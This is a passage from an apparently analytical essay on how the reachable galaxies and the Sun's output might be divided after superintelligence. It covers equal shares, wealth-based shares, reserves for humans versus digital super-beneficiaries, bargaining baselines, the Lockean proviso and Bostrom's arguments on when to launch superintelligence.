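The scenario's epilogue and a supplement on space governance cover everything beyond Earth. Alexander says the team moved this material out of the main text because it feared descriptions of galaxy auctions would put off policymakers in Washington.

*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* outlines the scheme, in which people everywhere receive claims to resources in space and may then sell them. Rich people use what they own on Earth to buy other people's galaxies, so control of space eventually reflects who was wealthy before advanced AI. A scheme that starts by spreading claims widely can therefore end close to (150, 11, 11), so the post argues for banning the sales.

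The supplement also suggests releasing the resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on. Dividing the first tenth equally would give each living person a quarter of a galaxy. If each later wait were ten times as long as the one before, the last tenth would become available after ten billion years. Releasing resources slowly leaves some for people who don't exist yet and gives later generations a chance to correct a bad first round.

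The post's author prefers to divide space by distance. People would allocate everything within 1,000 light years now, and assign each further shell of the same thickness later, through some competition or civic process. The first sphere would be less than a billion-trillionth of the reachable volume, so almost everything would be left to allocate later. But this version would immediately settle who owns the stars that people alive today are most likely to care about.

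Another part of the plan sets aside 10% of the resources for people who behaved altruistically. This gives selfish people, who might otherwise race for position during the transition, a reason to behave well. A tenth of 20 billion galaxies is two billion, so if a million people qualified, each would receive 2,000 galaxies on top of an ordinary share of about two.

With so much at stake, people would work hard at appearing altruistic. The post calls this kind of reward unusually easy to game and one of the least likely parts of the scenario. Its author also doubts that the reward would change much, since people who face permanent inequality will tend to accumulate what they can instead of being good and hoping for a prize. That doubt seems less persuasive if the prize is a thousand times an ordinary share, and the harder problem is deciding who earned it.

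The scheme also includes universal rights, which apply in every galaxy regardless of who owns it. They forbid slavery and torture, though it may take superintelligent AI to work out exactly what counts as either. The post's author strongly supports this part. Shares alone would not stop owners from mistreating the people who live in their galaxies, so the future could still be terrible for some of those people.

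Someone would have to enforce these shares across distances that light takes millions of years to cross. The supplement suggests putting a "nightwatchman" superintelligence on every colonising probe to stop colonies from seizing what belongs to others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops this idea.

### A fraction of the Sun

A more modest proposal covers only the solar system and entitles every person to an equal fraction of the Sun's output. It works like Alaska's payments to its residents from oil money, with sunlight in place of oil.

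The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. An equal share for each of eight billion people would be about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, which is more than a quarter of the sunlight that reaches the Earth and over 2,000 times the power humanity now uses. An equal share of the reachable galaxies, about 2.5 per person, would be far larger. But most of those galaxies would take billions of years to reach, while spacecraft around the Sun could be collecting its light within decades or centuries. People who mainly care about their own lives and their children's might well value the share of the Sun more.

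In one version of the proposal, anyone may collect as much sunlight as their fraction allows. A company that wants more has to rent other people's fractions. Everyone enters an asking price in a public register, which matches the company with the cheapest fraction still available. Cheating would be difficult, because large solar collectors are hard to hide.

The rent would stay close to zero for a long time. If companies collect only 1% of the sunlight, 99 out of every 100 fractions have no tenant, and their owners will undercut one another to find one. Low rent has a benefit, since a heavy charge on the first collectors would slow down work that makes energy cheaper for everybody. But the Sun would provide hardly any income until sunlight became scarce, which might be many years after AI had taken most people's jobs. Even then, some people would find a tenant and others wouldn't, unless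 the register pooled the rent and paid everyone the same.

The proposal would also need separate protection for the light that falls on Earth, and it wouldn't cover other stars at all.

A good reason to decide early who owns the sun's energy is to make it harder for one group to seize it. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company with a temporary lead in technology could make that lead permanent by seizing unowned resources in the solar system, which might give it a billion times the energy that reaches the Earth. If everyone already owned a share of that energy, the leader would have to rent it from the rest of humanity or take it openly.

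### If the stars followed the money

If nobody adopts a rule like these, future resources may go to whoever owns the most now. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument for expecting this. Once AI does all the work, including founding companies, nobody can get rich by working. Everyone also gets equally good investment advice from AI, so all fortunes grow at the same rate and keep their relative size forever. The argument assumes that property rights survive superintelligence, an assumption that *On owning galaxies* attributes to a lack of imagination.

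The online essay *If the stars were given out today* calculates what each person would get if the stars were divided in proportion to current wealth. It uses wealth figures from the bank UBS and assumes 20 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each. The world's wealth is about $450 trillion, so every dollar is worth 4.4 million stars. The table shows the results in galaxies; an equal share would be 2.5 per person. People in the last two rows are also counted in the row for everyone above $1 million.

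| Present wealth | People | Share of world wealth | Galaxies per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 39.5% of the world | 0.5% | 0.03 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 42.7% | 12.6% | 0.74 |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 16.3% | 39.4% | 6 |
| Over $1 million | 1.5% | 47.5% | 79 |
| $1 billion to $50 billion | 2,638 people | 2.5% | 190,000 |
| Over $50 billion | 26 people | 0.6% | 4.9 million |

The 26 richest people would receive more than the poorest three billion combined. On these figures, anyone who owns less than about $56,000, which includes most of humanity, would do better under an equal division.

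Still, 0.03 of a galaxy is about three billion stars, and according to the essay, it is hard to imagine anyone being unsatisfied with so much available. But if humanity only ever settles the Milky Way, the poorest group would get about a sixth of a star each and the millionaires about 400, whereas an equal division would give everybody 12.5.

### In defence of existing ownership

Bostrom and colleagues include "continuity" among their requirements on allocation. They want a transition orderly enough for people to make agreements and rely on them. They also want to limit concentration, in which wealth and power end up in fewer hands, and "permutation", in which a person's future wealth has little to do with their present wealth. Ordinary people can fear permutation as much as billionaires do, because it would also wipe out pensions and savings.

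Letting shares follow ownership avoids permutation, but it makes the existing concentration of ownership permanent. Continuity is mainly a reason to let people keep what they have, and nobody owns a galaxy yet. Dividing the galaxies equally would take nothing from today's millionaires, who would keep their houses and companies and each receive two and a half galaxies.

The argument from incentives is stronger. In 2025, Nick Bostrom proposed a model called open global investment, in which private companies develop advanced AI and investors all over the world can buy shares in them. People who invest in AI under today's rules expect to keep the returns. If governments might confiscate those returns later, fewer people would invest, and those who already had would fight the change. The model also lets outsiders gain from AI without relying on anyone's generosity.

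But a chance to buy a share is much less than a guarantee of one. People in the poorest group own about $700 on average. If they invested all of it and earned the same return as everyone else, they would end up with the 0.03 of a galaxy shown in the table.

Ownership can also create bad incentives. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* argues that if people expect to keep forever whatever they hold when advanced AI arrives, they will take reckless bets and oppose any safety measure that might delay their returns. A rule that encourages investment in AI will encourage these reckless bets too.

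Basing shares on existing ownership might at least cause fewer disputes, because courts and registries already track who owns most things, and nobody would have to decide who has been altruistic or who counts as a person. This advantage is smaller for space, where no registry exists. Someone would still have to decide that a dollar on Earth entitles its owner to 4.4 million stars, and the three billion people with almost no dollars could reasonably object.

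### Rewarding the people who created the risk

The most serious objection to the ownership rule comes from the argument about risk. Under the rule, founders and early investors in AI companies would receive some of the largest holdings. If their work has made a catastrophe more likely, they owe everyone else compensation, yet the rule would leave other people's descendants living in a universe that largely belongs to these founders and investors.

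A defender of open global investment can reply that capitalism has never tied rewards closely to a person's effect on the risk of catastrophe. These investors followed the rules of their time, and most of society encouraged them. On this view, it would be better to blame them, if they deserve blame, than to take their property after the fact. This is a fair defence of their company shares, but a much weaker argument for giving them the stars as well.

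Governments could also tax the winners without abandoning the model, for example by adding ten percentage points to the tax on incomes above a trillion dollars. The model would rule out only rates so close to 100% that they amounted to confiscation. Governments could also make AI companies liable for accidents that come close to disaster and require them to carry insurance, so that they start paying for the risk before a disaster that would leave no one alive to compensate.

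A society could also combine the two rules, for example by dividing a tenth of all galaxies equally and the rest in proportion to present wealth. The poorest group would then hold about 0.28 of a galaxy each instead of 0.03, almost nine times as much. The 26 richest people would hold 4.4 million each instead of 4.9 million. Under logarithmic utility, the poorest would gain the utility of about three doublings of their share, and the richest would lose less than a sixth of the utility of one doubling.

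## The case for using most resources where they do the most good

Dividing the galaxies equally, by present wealth, or by some mix of the two gives all of them to people who are already alive. Someone who holds the total-value view would first ask what those people were going to do with the galaxies.

The same star could light a private park with one visitor or power computers that support an enormous number of happy minds. *Superintelligence 8*, an online commentary on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), estimates that the reachable resources could support at least 10⁵⁸ emulated human lives, which are lived by detailed computer simulations of human brains. An equal share for each of eight billion people could support about 10⁴⁸ such lives. If someone leaves their guaranteed galaxies empty, then on the total-value view the guarantee has prevented all the happiness those lives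 would have contained. Believers in total value count everyone's well-being equally, including that of beings who will exist only if someone creates them. People alive today matter as much as anyone else on this view, but there are only eight billion of them, compared with at least 10⁵⁸ possible emulated lives.

### From the utility monster to digital minds

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick attacked utilitarianism with an imaginary creature, the utility monster, which gains far more well-being from anything it consumes than people lose by giving it up. If a loaf of bread adds 1 unit to a person's well-being and 1,000 units to the monster's, total well-being is highest when the monster eats every loaf and the people starve. Nozick thought a theory with this consequence must be wrong. The disabled person in Sen's example gets less income by the same logic, but in Nozick's example all of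 humanity is in that position.

A utilitarian could once reply that no such creature exists. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that AI may produce some in the form of digital minds, conscious beings that run on computers. They use the term *super-beneficiary* for a being that turns resources into well-being far more efficiently than any human, because they consider "utility monster" an insulting name for a being that may simply have a very good life.

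They describe nine ways in which a digital mind might benefit more from resources than we do, and they think it likely that at least one would work. The plainest is that it might need less energy. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds going for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. A digital mind might also live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year, because computer chips operate millions of times faster than human neurons fire. Running faster takes more hardware, but up to a point the amount of experience grows almost in proportion to the hardware. Such a mind could therefore keep benefiting from more resources long after a human had run out of uses for them.

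Digital minds might also enjoy themselves more. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, whereas no single meal matters as much. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, and an engineer designing a digital mind could correct the imbalance. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, it would be even easier to produce, because an engineer could build a mind that wants only for at least fourteen stars to exist, which they already do.

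David Mathers (2022) doubts several of these routes in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*. Shulman and Bostrom include the ease of copying software, but a billion digital minds that each used as much as a human would get no more well-being out of the same resources than a billion humans do. A mind that never tired of a pleasure might get stuck repeating it, which would be a poor life if a good one needs a balance of friendship, knowledge and other things. Mathers also suspects that the greatest pleasures of all conscious minds may be equally intense, since it is hard to say what would make one mind's greatest pleasure stronger than another's.

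If he is right, the case rests mainly on cost and speed. A mind like ours that cost a hundredth as much to support would still be a super-beneficiary. But Mathers notes that Shulman and Bostrom call low costs plausible but offer little evidence for them.

The problem remains even if we reject utilitarianism. Most people think that those who would benefit most from public aid or natural resources have a strong claim to them. Super-beneficiaries could therefore have stronger claims than humans and receive these resources without anyone violating a right.

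### Is an unlived life a loss?

A person who wanted to protect humanity could refuse to create super-beneficiaries. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has defended a refusal of this kind, on the grounds that once such beings existed we might owe them everything. Nothing is lost by refusing if, in Jan Narveson's phrase, morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On this view, an empty galaxy is no worse than a full one, because nobody suffers from never having existed.

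Shulman and Bostrom reply that if we have duties only to people who already exist, we have no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, which few people accept. Mathers answers that one can consider it neutral to create happy people and still think it good to prevent harm to whoever comes to exist. This seems right, so one can consistently hold that nothing is lost if a guarantee for humans means fewer happy lives are created. But this view no longer supports the guarantee once super-beneficiaries exist, because their happiness then counts too.

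### Keeping a small part for humans

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: A gives all resources to humans, B gives all to super-beneficiaries, and C gives 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. They estimate that C is about 99.99% as good as B for someone who wants the greatest total, and that it may be at least 90% as desirable as A from an ordinary human point of view.

If the reachable universe contains 20 billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each, 0.01% of it is two million galaxies. Divided equally among eight billion people, that comes to 25 million stars each. Someone who thinks twice the resources make twice the value gives up at most 0.01% of what they wanted, and less if people use their stars to live happily.

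The 90% figure is harder to justify. Mathers complains that Shulman and Bostrom don't explain how they reached it, and guesses that they relied on diminishing returns. One way to check it is to assume logarithmic utility, so that each doubling of power adds the same benefit. Humanity now uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts. If every star shone like the Sun, all the reachable stars would give off nearly 8 × 10⁴⁷ watts, so policy A would give people about 115 doublings of the power they have now. Policy C would give them about 13 fewer, leaving 102, or 88% of the gain, which is close to the published guess.

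Bostrom had suggested a much smaller reserve in *Superintelligence*. He imagined an AI that does whatever is morally right and discovers that this means producing as much pleasure as possible. It would turn the universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to generate pleasure efficiently. Human brains are not the most efficient arrangement, so we would all die. Bostrom preferred to set aside the Milky Way for humans and animals and let the AI convert the rest.

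The table applies the same logarithmic calculation to reserves of different sizes.

| Reserved for humans | Stars per person | Part of the greatest possible human gain | Most that the total-value view loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Milky Way | 12.5 | 70% | One part in 20 billion |
| 0.01% (policy C) | 25 million | 88% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 2.5 billion | 94% | 1% |
| 10% | 25 billion | 97% | 10% |
| Everything (policy A) | 250 billion | 100% | 100% |

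Policy C reserves two million times as much as the Milky Way proposal, but it is only 18 percentage points better for humans. Each further tenfold increase in the reserve adds three points for humans and takes ten times as much from the other side as the previous increase. The arithmetic gives no particular reason to choose 0.01%, and a negotiator for either side could reasonably ask for a different row of the table. The Milky Way does have the advantage that its stars are within about 100,000 light years, while most of policy C's two million galaxies could be billions of light years away.

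### A small fraction of an enormous number

In *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the Milky Way proposal. Bostrom had said that the good left after setting aside the reserve is nearly as great "in fractional terms", and that choosing the reserve is compatible with giving morality great weight. Häggström replies that the choice affects only the Milky Way, so happiness in other galaxies is irrelevant to judging it. Within the Milky Way, the choice might mean 10²⁴ thriving beings instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. He compares the talk of fractions to excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive.

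His objection is stronger against policy C. If the reachable resources could support 10⁵⁸ lives, 0.01% of them could support 10⁵⁴, so the reserve might mean about 10⁴⁴ fewer lives for every person it protects. Häggström admits that he, too, would be inclined to keep the Milky Way, but he doesn't see how that choice could be compatible with giving morality great weight.

If morality demands the greatest total, he seems to be right, but fractions matter when two sides bargain. Suppose believers in total value and defenders of humanity are about to fight over the future. The believers will impose policy B if they win, and the defenders will impose policy A. Each side regards the other's victory as worth almost nothing. Policy C would give the believers 99.99% of what they want, so they should accept it unless they are more than 99.99% sure of winning. It would give the defenders 90%, so they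 should accept it unless their own chance is above 90%. Both sides do better with the compromise across nearly the whole range of odds.

Drexler's argument for fair shares worked badly for actors who value every unit of resources equally, because sharing would take away half of what they wanted. Policy C suits such actors because it takes so little from them. Shulman and Bostrom add that someone unsure which side is right can favour Policy C as a hedge against moral error. They also expect both sides to agree on preventing superhumanly bad lives, since a technology that can produce bliss with very few resources could presumably produce misery with just as few.

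### What the compromise depends on

The compromise works only if there is a great deal to divide. In 2017, 0.01% of the world economy came to about a dollar per person. Even without resources from other galaxies, an equal share of 0.01% of the Sun's output would be nearly 5 trillion watts per person, about a quarter of the power that all of humanity uses now.

It also works only if people's wants level off. If a person's well-being rose in proportion to their resources, policy C would be worth 0.01% of policy A to them, not 90%. Mathers recalls that Bostrom himself once suggested that advanced technology might open up new, resource-intensive ways for humans to reach very high well-being. Some people might choose to become digital minds and come to want as much as a super-beneficiary does. People with moral aims for the whole universe may not be satisfied with 25 million stars either.

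Policy C reserves resources for humanity as a group but leaves open how people should divide them. If people divided them in proportion to present wealth, the poorest 40% would get about 300,000 stars each, and the 26 richest people would get nearly 50 trillion each. Guaranteeing each person a share would require a second rule for dividing the reserve.

Neither side's theory requires the compromise, policy C. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that a simple utilitarian would hand everything to existing super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once it was no longer useful. Someone who cares only about humans would keep everything for humans. Each side accepts policy C because it might lose or its theory might be wrong. Once a side had won, only the chance that its theory was wrong would give it a reason to keep the agreement.

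Shulman and Bostrom therefore suggest creating digital minds that want to honour the arrangement. They compare this to how societies protect minorities with expensive needs, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. Many people would object to engineering a child's genes so that it grew up loyal to its elders, and the same objection might apply here. Shulman and Bostrom answer that a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, whereas parents can leave their child's to nature. They also think the preference could be a light one that doesn't conflict with the mind's other wishes. Neither answer settles whether consent counts for much when one party has designed the other to give it.

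### Fairness between groups

If well-being is the only value, it is hard to find a principled reason to keep humans. Suppose the resources that support one happy human could instead support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times as much well-being. Replacing that human would raise both total and average well-being. The same is true of each remaining human, so the best world would have no humans in it. Giving extra weight to the worse off doesn't change this conclusion, because ten blissful beings still add more value than one happy human.

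*Group prioritarianism* gives the extra weight to worse-off groups instead of worse-off individuals. It takes the total well-being of each group, applies a function that rises more and more slowly as well-being increases, and adds the results. If super-beneficiaries are 1,000 times as efficient as humans and the function is a square root, the best division gives humans about 0.1% of all resources. If they are 10,000 times as efficient, humans get about 0.01%, as in policy C. If the function is a logarithm instead, humans get half, however efficient the super-beneficiaries are.

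This gives a fairness-based reason for what was otherwise only a bargain. But the human share ranges from 0.01% to 50% depending on which function is chosen, and under the square root it shrinks towards zero as super-beneficiaries improve. Humans also get nothing if they and the super-beneficiaries are treated as a single group instead of separate ones. The view has odd consequences among humans as well. It could favour adding one moderately happy member to a tiny aristocracy over doubling the well-being of everyone in a vast, poor population.

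### Acting on what people would want

People could leave the division of resources to a process instead of choosing it in advance. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes one in which a superintelligence would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would then act on those wishes where they agree. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his instructions without giving him what he wants.

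Yudkowsky meant this as a starting point. It could be replaced with a constitution, a legislature or something else, depending on humanity's improved wishes. He considered AI programmers "ordinary shmucks" with no right to a larger vote than anyone else. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a version that gives every living human equal weight. Under that version, people would have an equal say in what happens to the galaxies but wouldn't be guaranteed ownership of any.

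The process weighs how strongly people want something as well as how many want it. Yudkowsky writes that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. According to Arbital, this would probably protect animals, since few people would gain much from hurting them in a world with superintelligence and a minority would object strongly. The same weighting might protect a reserve for humans if they cared much more about keeping it than others did about taking it.

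Some defenders of extrapolated volition expect people's selfish wants to be satisfied almost at once, leaving nearly all of the resources for the welfare of other minds. It could then lead to something like policy C without anyone fixing a percentage. But a comment on Arbital's page argues that abundance would be enough only for people who want happy, normal lives. Many also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and those wishes compete for resources. It adds that giving everyone equal weight would greatly reduce the influence of AI researchers, investors and regulators, who might then prefer to fight the plan.

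People's improved wishes might also be terrible. Arbital considers the case where 90% of humanity, even after reflection, would want to own artificial people as slaves. It suggests checking whether the project's contributors would approve of the result, judged by their own extrapolated wishes. If they wouldn't, the AI would repeat the process without the parts of people's wishes that would lead them to ignore everyone else if they had the power. If the contributors would reject the second result too, the AI would shut down.

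Another danger is that a terrible outcome without a deal could let a few people demand everything. Suppose that, if people fail to agree, one person chosen at random becomes dictator, and that 1% of people would use this power to create a hell for everyone else. If hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, a 1% chance of hell outweighs a 99% chance of heaven, so the lottery is worse for most people than getting nothing. The 1% could then demand the entire future in return for leaving the others alone, and everyone would be better off than under the lottery. Arbital concludes that nobody should bargain from that starting point.

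## Better off compared with what?

In Arbital's example, a deal that gives 1% of people the entire future passes the Pareto test only because the alternative, a lottery that might end in hell, is so bad. The same deal fails if the alternative is an equal division of the future, because the other 99% lose their whole share. A promise to leave everyone better off therefore means little without a stated baseline.

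### One person and five baselines

Suppose a woman has 10 units of resources now. By some later date she would have had 25 if nobody had built superintelligence, and 40 if the world had built it and divided everything equally. She actually receives 20.

The table adds two baselines that depend on how other people behave. An uncontrolled race to build superintelligence would have left her with 5. If she refused every deal, she would have 2, because she has lost her job to machines.

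| Baseline | What she would have | Change if she receives 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Her life today | 10 | +10 |
| No superintelligence | 25 | −5 |
| Equal division | 40 | −20 |
| Uncontrolled race | 5 | +15 |
| Refusing to cooperate | 2 | +18 |

A company could tell her that its plan has doubled her resources, a critic could reply that she has a fifth less than she would otherwise have had and only half of an equal share, and both would be right. Her losses alone make the outcome fail the strict Pareto test against two of the five baselines, however much everyone else gains.

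Drexler uses her life today as the baseline. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* compares the future with "the current state", which suits his purpose because rivals tend to judge an offer against their current position. But a baseline fixed at today's level gets easier to beat every year, and it credits superintelligence with growth that would have happened anyway. Bostrom and colleagues note that world output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century. At that pace, someone with 10 would reach 25 in about 46 years without superintelligence.

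The argument that developers owe people compensation for risk implies the second baseline, life without superintelligence. A court that awards damages normally tries to put victims where they would have been without the injury, not where they were before it. By that standard, the woman is still owed 5.

People who think that nobody can stop superintelligence often compare their plans with an uncontrolled race. Kokotajlo defends Plan A this way, despite its dangers. The comparison is a sensible way to choose between available options, but some of the people making it are also in the race. Bostrom and colleagues describe how racing developers might invest less in safety research, refuse delays for testing and avoid control methods that slow their systems down. Each of these choices makes the race more dangerous, and so makes any alternative those developers propose look more generous.

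Equal division is the baseline behind most complaints about permanent inequality. John Rawls used it as a benchmark in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he accepted departures from equality only if they worked to everyone's advantage. This baseline makes the Pareto test very strict. If three people divide 120 units, only (40, 40, 40) passes, because any other division leaves somebody below 40. An unequal outcome can pass only if inequality makes the total larger, as in (90, 41, 41).

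The last baseline, what each side could secure by refusing to cooperate, is the one that negotiators use. It's also the easiest to manipulate.

### How bargaining rewards the stronger side

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a theory of what two rational parties would agree on. Each has a *disagreement payoff*, which is what it gets if the talks fail. Nash assumed that the parties wouldn't accept one agreement if another was better for both, that parties in identical positions would get identical results, that the units used to measure payoffs wouldn't affect the agreement, and that removing an option nobody would have chosen wouldn't change it. The only solution that satisfies all four conditions is the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement payoffs.

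If the parties can divide a total freely and value every unit equally, each side gets its disagreement payoff plus half of the surplus. Suppose the total is 100 and the disagreement payoffs are (60, 10). These sum to 70, so the surplus is 30. Each side gets 15 more than it could get alone, which gives (75, 25). If the disagreement payoffs are instead (10, 10), the surplus is 80 and the result is (50, 50).

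Diminishing returns leave the poorer party slightly worse off. If both parties have logarithmic utility, disagreement payoffs of (60, 10) lead to a split of about (77, 23), because the poorer party values each extra unit more and so gives up more to be sure of a deal.

Growth can make the division fairer, but only if the parties need each other to achieve the growth. If cooperation raised the total to 10,000 while the disagreement payoffs stayed at (60, 10), the split would be almost equal, at (5,025, 4,975). If the disagreement payoffs also grew, to (6,000, 1,000), the split would be 75–25 again.

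When the total is 100, the first side gets 50 plus half of the difference between the two disagreement payoffs. It can therefore gain by raising its own disagreement payoff or by lowering the other side's. Suppose A could have 60 without a deal and B could have 35. They would agree on (62.5, 37.5). If A first sabotages B's data centres and cuts B's disagreement payoff to 10, they agree on (75, 25). This is a Pareto improvement on (60, 10), and B is right to accept it. Yet B ends up with 10 less than the 35 it could have had without a deal if A had not sabotaged it.

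A can even gain from a threat that would hurt A. Starting from (10, 10), A might threaten a war that would leave A with 5 and B with −25, where a negative number means worse than having nothing. A would then be 30 better off than B if the threat were carried out, so the bargain moves from (50, 50) to (65, 35) without a war. In 1953 Nash extended his theory to cover such threats by having each side choose its threat before the bargaining starts.

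### Leaving threats out

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, a post on the theory of bargaining, proposes ignoring any fallback that a party would choose only for its effect on the negotiations. A fallback would count only if the other side could honestly say "this is legitimately my best response to you". The disagreement point would then be a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of actions in which each side does the best it can for itself, given what the other does. If A would walk away with 10 when talks fail, because war would leave it with only 5, then war doesn't count as the fallback. The fallback is (10, 10) and the result goes back to (50, 50).

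This seems right for threats made out of spite, but it doesn't protect people from an opponent who gains by attacking them. Suppose A controls the first superintelligent system and could take 90 of the 100 units, leaving B with nothing. Taking them is A's best response, so the disagreement point is (90, 0) and the bargain gives B only 5. A could also prepare its threat beforehand, for instance by building weapons that take so few resources to use that A gains more by attacking than by walking away. The attack would then count as A's real fallback, even though A had prepared it as a threat.

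The philosopher David Gauthier went further in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He imagined slave owners who offer to free their slaves if the slaves promise to keep serving them. Everyone seems to gain, because the owners no longer pay for overseers and the slaves are no longer beaten. But once the slaves are free, they have no reason to keep a promise that made sense only under coercion. Gauthier concluded that a fair bargain can't start from advantages that one side gained by making the other worse off than it would have been in the first side's absence. In the sabotage example, this returns B's fallback to 35.

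The rule requires a baseline for comparison, and nobody knows how to set one for superintelligence. AI companies trained their systems on text written by hundreds of millions of people, so without everyone else a company might have almost nothing, though it would presumably dispute that estimate.

### The first claim to an unowned galaxy

Gauthier adapted his rule from an older dispute about land. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke argued that a person can come to own unowned land by working it, at least where there is "enough, and as good, left in common for others". Philosophers call this condition the *Lockean proviso*. It matters in practice for space, because nobody owns the galaxies and one company or country may be able to claim them first.

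Robert Nozick pointed out in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a strict reading of the condition might forbid all ownership of scarce land. Suppose Zoe finds no good land left. Then Yusuf, who took the last plot, broke the condition. Xavier, who took the plot before that, therefore left Yusuf with nothing he could rightfully take, so Xavier broke it too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier owner, back to the first person who fenced off land.

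Nozick therefore proposed a weaker condition. A person may take something unowned as long as nobody ends up worse off than if everyone could still use it freely. The owner can meet this condition by compensating anyone who would otherwise lose. This is close to a Pareto test with unowned resources as the baseline. Nozick admitted that choosing the baseline needed more investigation than he gave it.

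Under Nozick's version of Locke's proviso, a company could perhaps claim all 20 billion reachable galaxies without paying anyone, because no one alive today can use a distant galaxy and so no one loses in the short term. Locke's own wording would forbid the claim, since it leaves nothing for others. Over a longer period, Nozick's version also gives a different answer. If another country could have launched its own probes twenty years later, it loses galaxies it would otherwise have reached, and the company owes it something. How much depends on a forecast of what latecomers could have done.

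G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher, made the best-known criticism of this baseline. Suppose two people each get 10 from land they share. One of them fences it all and hires the other, so the owner now gets 100 and the worker gets 12. Nozick's condition allows this because 12 is more than 10. But if the second person had fenced the land first, the shares might have been reversed, and if the two had owned it jointly, they could have negotiated something in between. Nozick compares the outcome only with leaving the land unowned, and Cohen saw no good reason to ignore the other possibilities. Cohen also objected that the worker now has to take orders, which is a loss even if they earn more.

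Left-libertarians such as Hillel Steiner agree with Nozick that people own themselves and what they make, but hold that everyone has an equal claim to natural resources. Their baseline is therefore an equal share of those resources, and anyone who takes more owes everyone else the value of the excess. The proposal to give each person a fraction of the Sun's output follows the same reasoning.

David Schmidtz has defended first owners by arguing that latecomers usually do much better than the first owners did. The English settlers who reached Jamestown in 1607 got land almost for free, but most of them soon died of hunger and disease. People who arrived centuries later found cities, doctors and shops. This defense works well when the first owner does most to make a resource valuable. It is weaker for a company that sends out self-replicating probes and waits, because the company takes almost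 none of the settlers' risks and the stars were giving off energy before it did anything.

### Ageing and death

The baselines so far have measured resources, but for most people now alive, the most important fact about life without superintelligence is that they will die. Kokotajlo's comparison with Russian roulette suggests that people who refuse to play will be safe. Bostrom (2026) rejects this comparison in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and prefers one with a patient who has severe heart disease and is considering a dangerous operation. There is no risk-free option, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone else will die eventually.

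Bostrom starts with a simple model in which the average person has 40 more years to live without superintelligence, since global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If superintelligence cured ageing, people might face the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds for life. That rate is around 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence now has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true when *x* is below about 97%.

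The formula's result depends heavily on a person's age and on how much superintelligence would extend life. The table gives the risk below which launching now raises a person's life expectancy.

| Years left without superintelligence | If success gives 1,400 years | If success adds 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.6% | 80% |
| 40 | 97% | 33% |
| 70 | 95% | 22% |

If success would add only 20 years and the risk were 50%, an immediate launch would improve the prospects of the person with 5 years left and worsen those of the other two. Bostrom acknowledges that, other things equal, people who are old, sick or poor should prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable.

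Waiting creates the same conflict. Suppose a ten-year delay would cut the risk of catastrophe from 30% to 10%, and success would give everyone 1,400 more years of life. A young woman who is sure to survive the delay can expect 980 years if superintelligence is launched now and 1,270 if it is delayed. An old man who will die in five years can expect 980 years if it is launched now and five if it is delayed. Neither choice is a Pareto improvement on the other. At the current rate, about 620 million people would die during those ten years.

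Whether the delay harms the old man also depends on the baseline. He would have died in five years in a world without superintelligence, so he loses nothing compared with that world, but he loses almost a thousand years compared with an immediate launch. Supporters of a pause will tend to blame his death on the disease, and opponents on the pause.

Bostrom's more detailed models allow for safety research that gradually lowers the risk, for people who care less about the distant future, and for the possibility that a tenth century of life is worth less than the first. A moderate value for this last effect, which he takes from health economics, would lower the simple model's 97% to about 93%. In these models, it is often best to reach the necessary technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it. Longer delays are better when the initial risk is high and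 safety research is fairly slow.

Medicine might also improve without superintelligence. If ordinary research gave people 700 years of life, the threshold in the simple model would drop from 97% to 50%. Bostrom agrees that such a breakthrough could justify waiting much longer. He imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years, so that a delay of 50 years would do them no more harm than a delay of under ten years does now. He doesn't estimate how likely this is, although it could change his results more than several of the factors he models in detail.

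Olle Häggström, who criticised Bostrom's plan to reserve the Milky Way for humans, finds the paper reckless. *Full speed ahead!* argues that life expectancy is a poor guide to what people want. If ordinary people were asked what risk of extinction in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, Häggström expects that most would reject even 1% and find the suggestion absurd. This is a guess that a good survey could test. Bostrom warns that people may misunderstand their own interests, and that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

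Häggström's complaint about consent is harder to answer. He thinks that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He points out that Bostrom never mentions consent. The comparison with surgery supports Häggström, because a surgeon who operates on a competent patient without asking wrongs that patient, even if the risk was worth taking and the operation worked.

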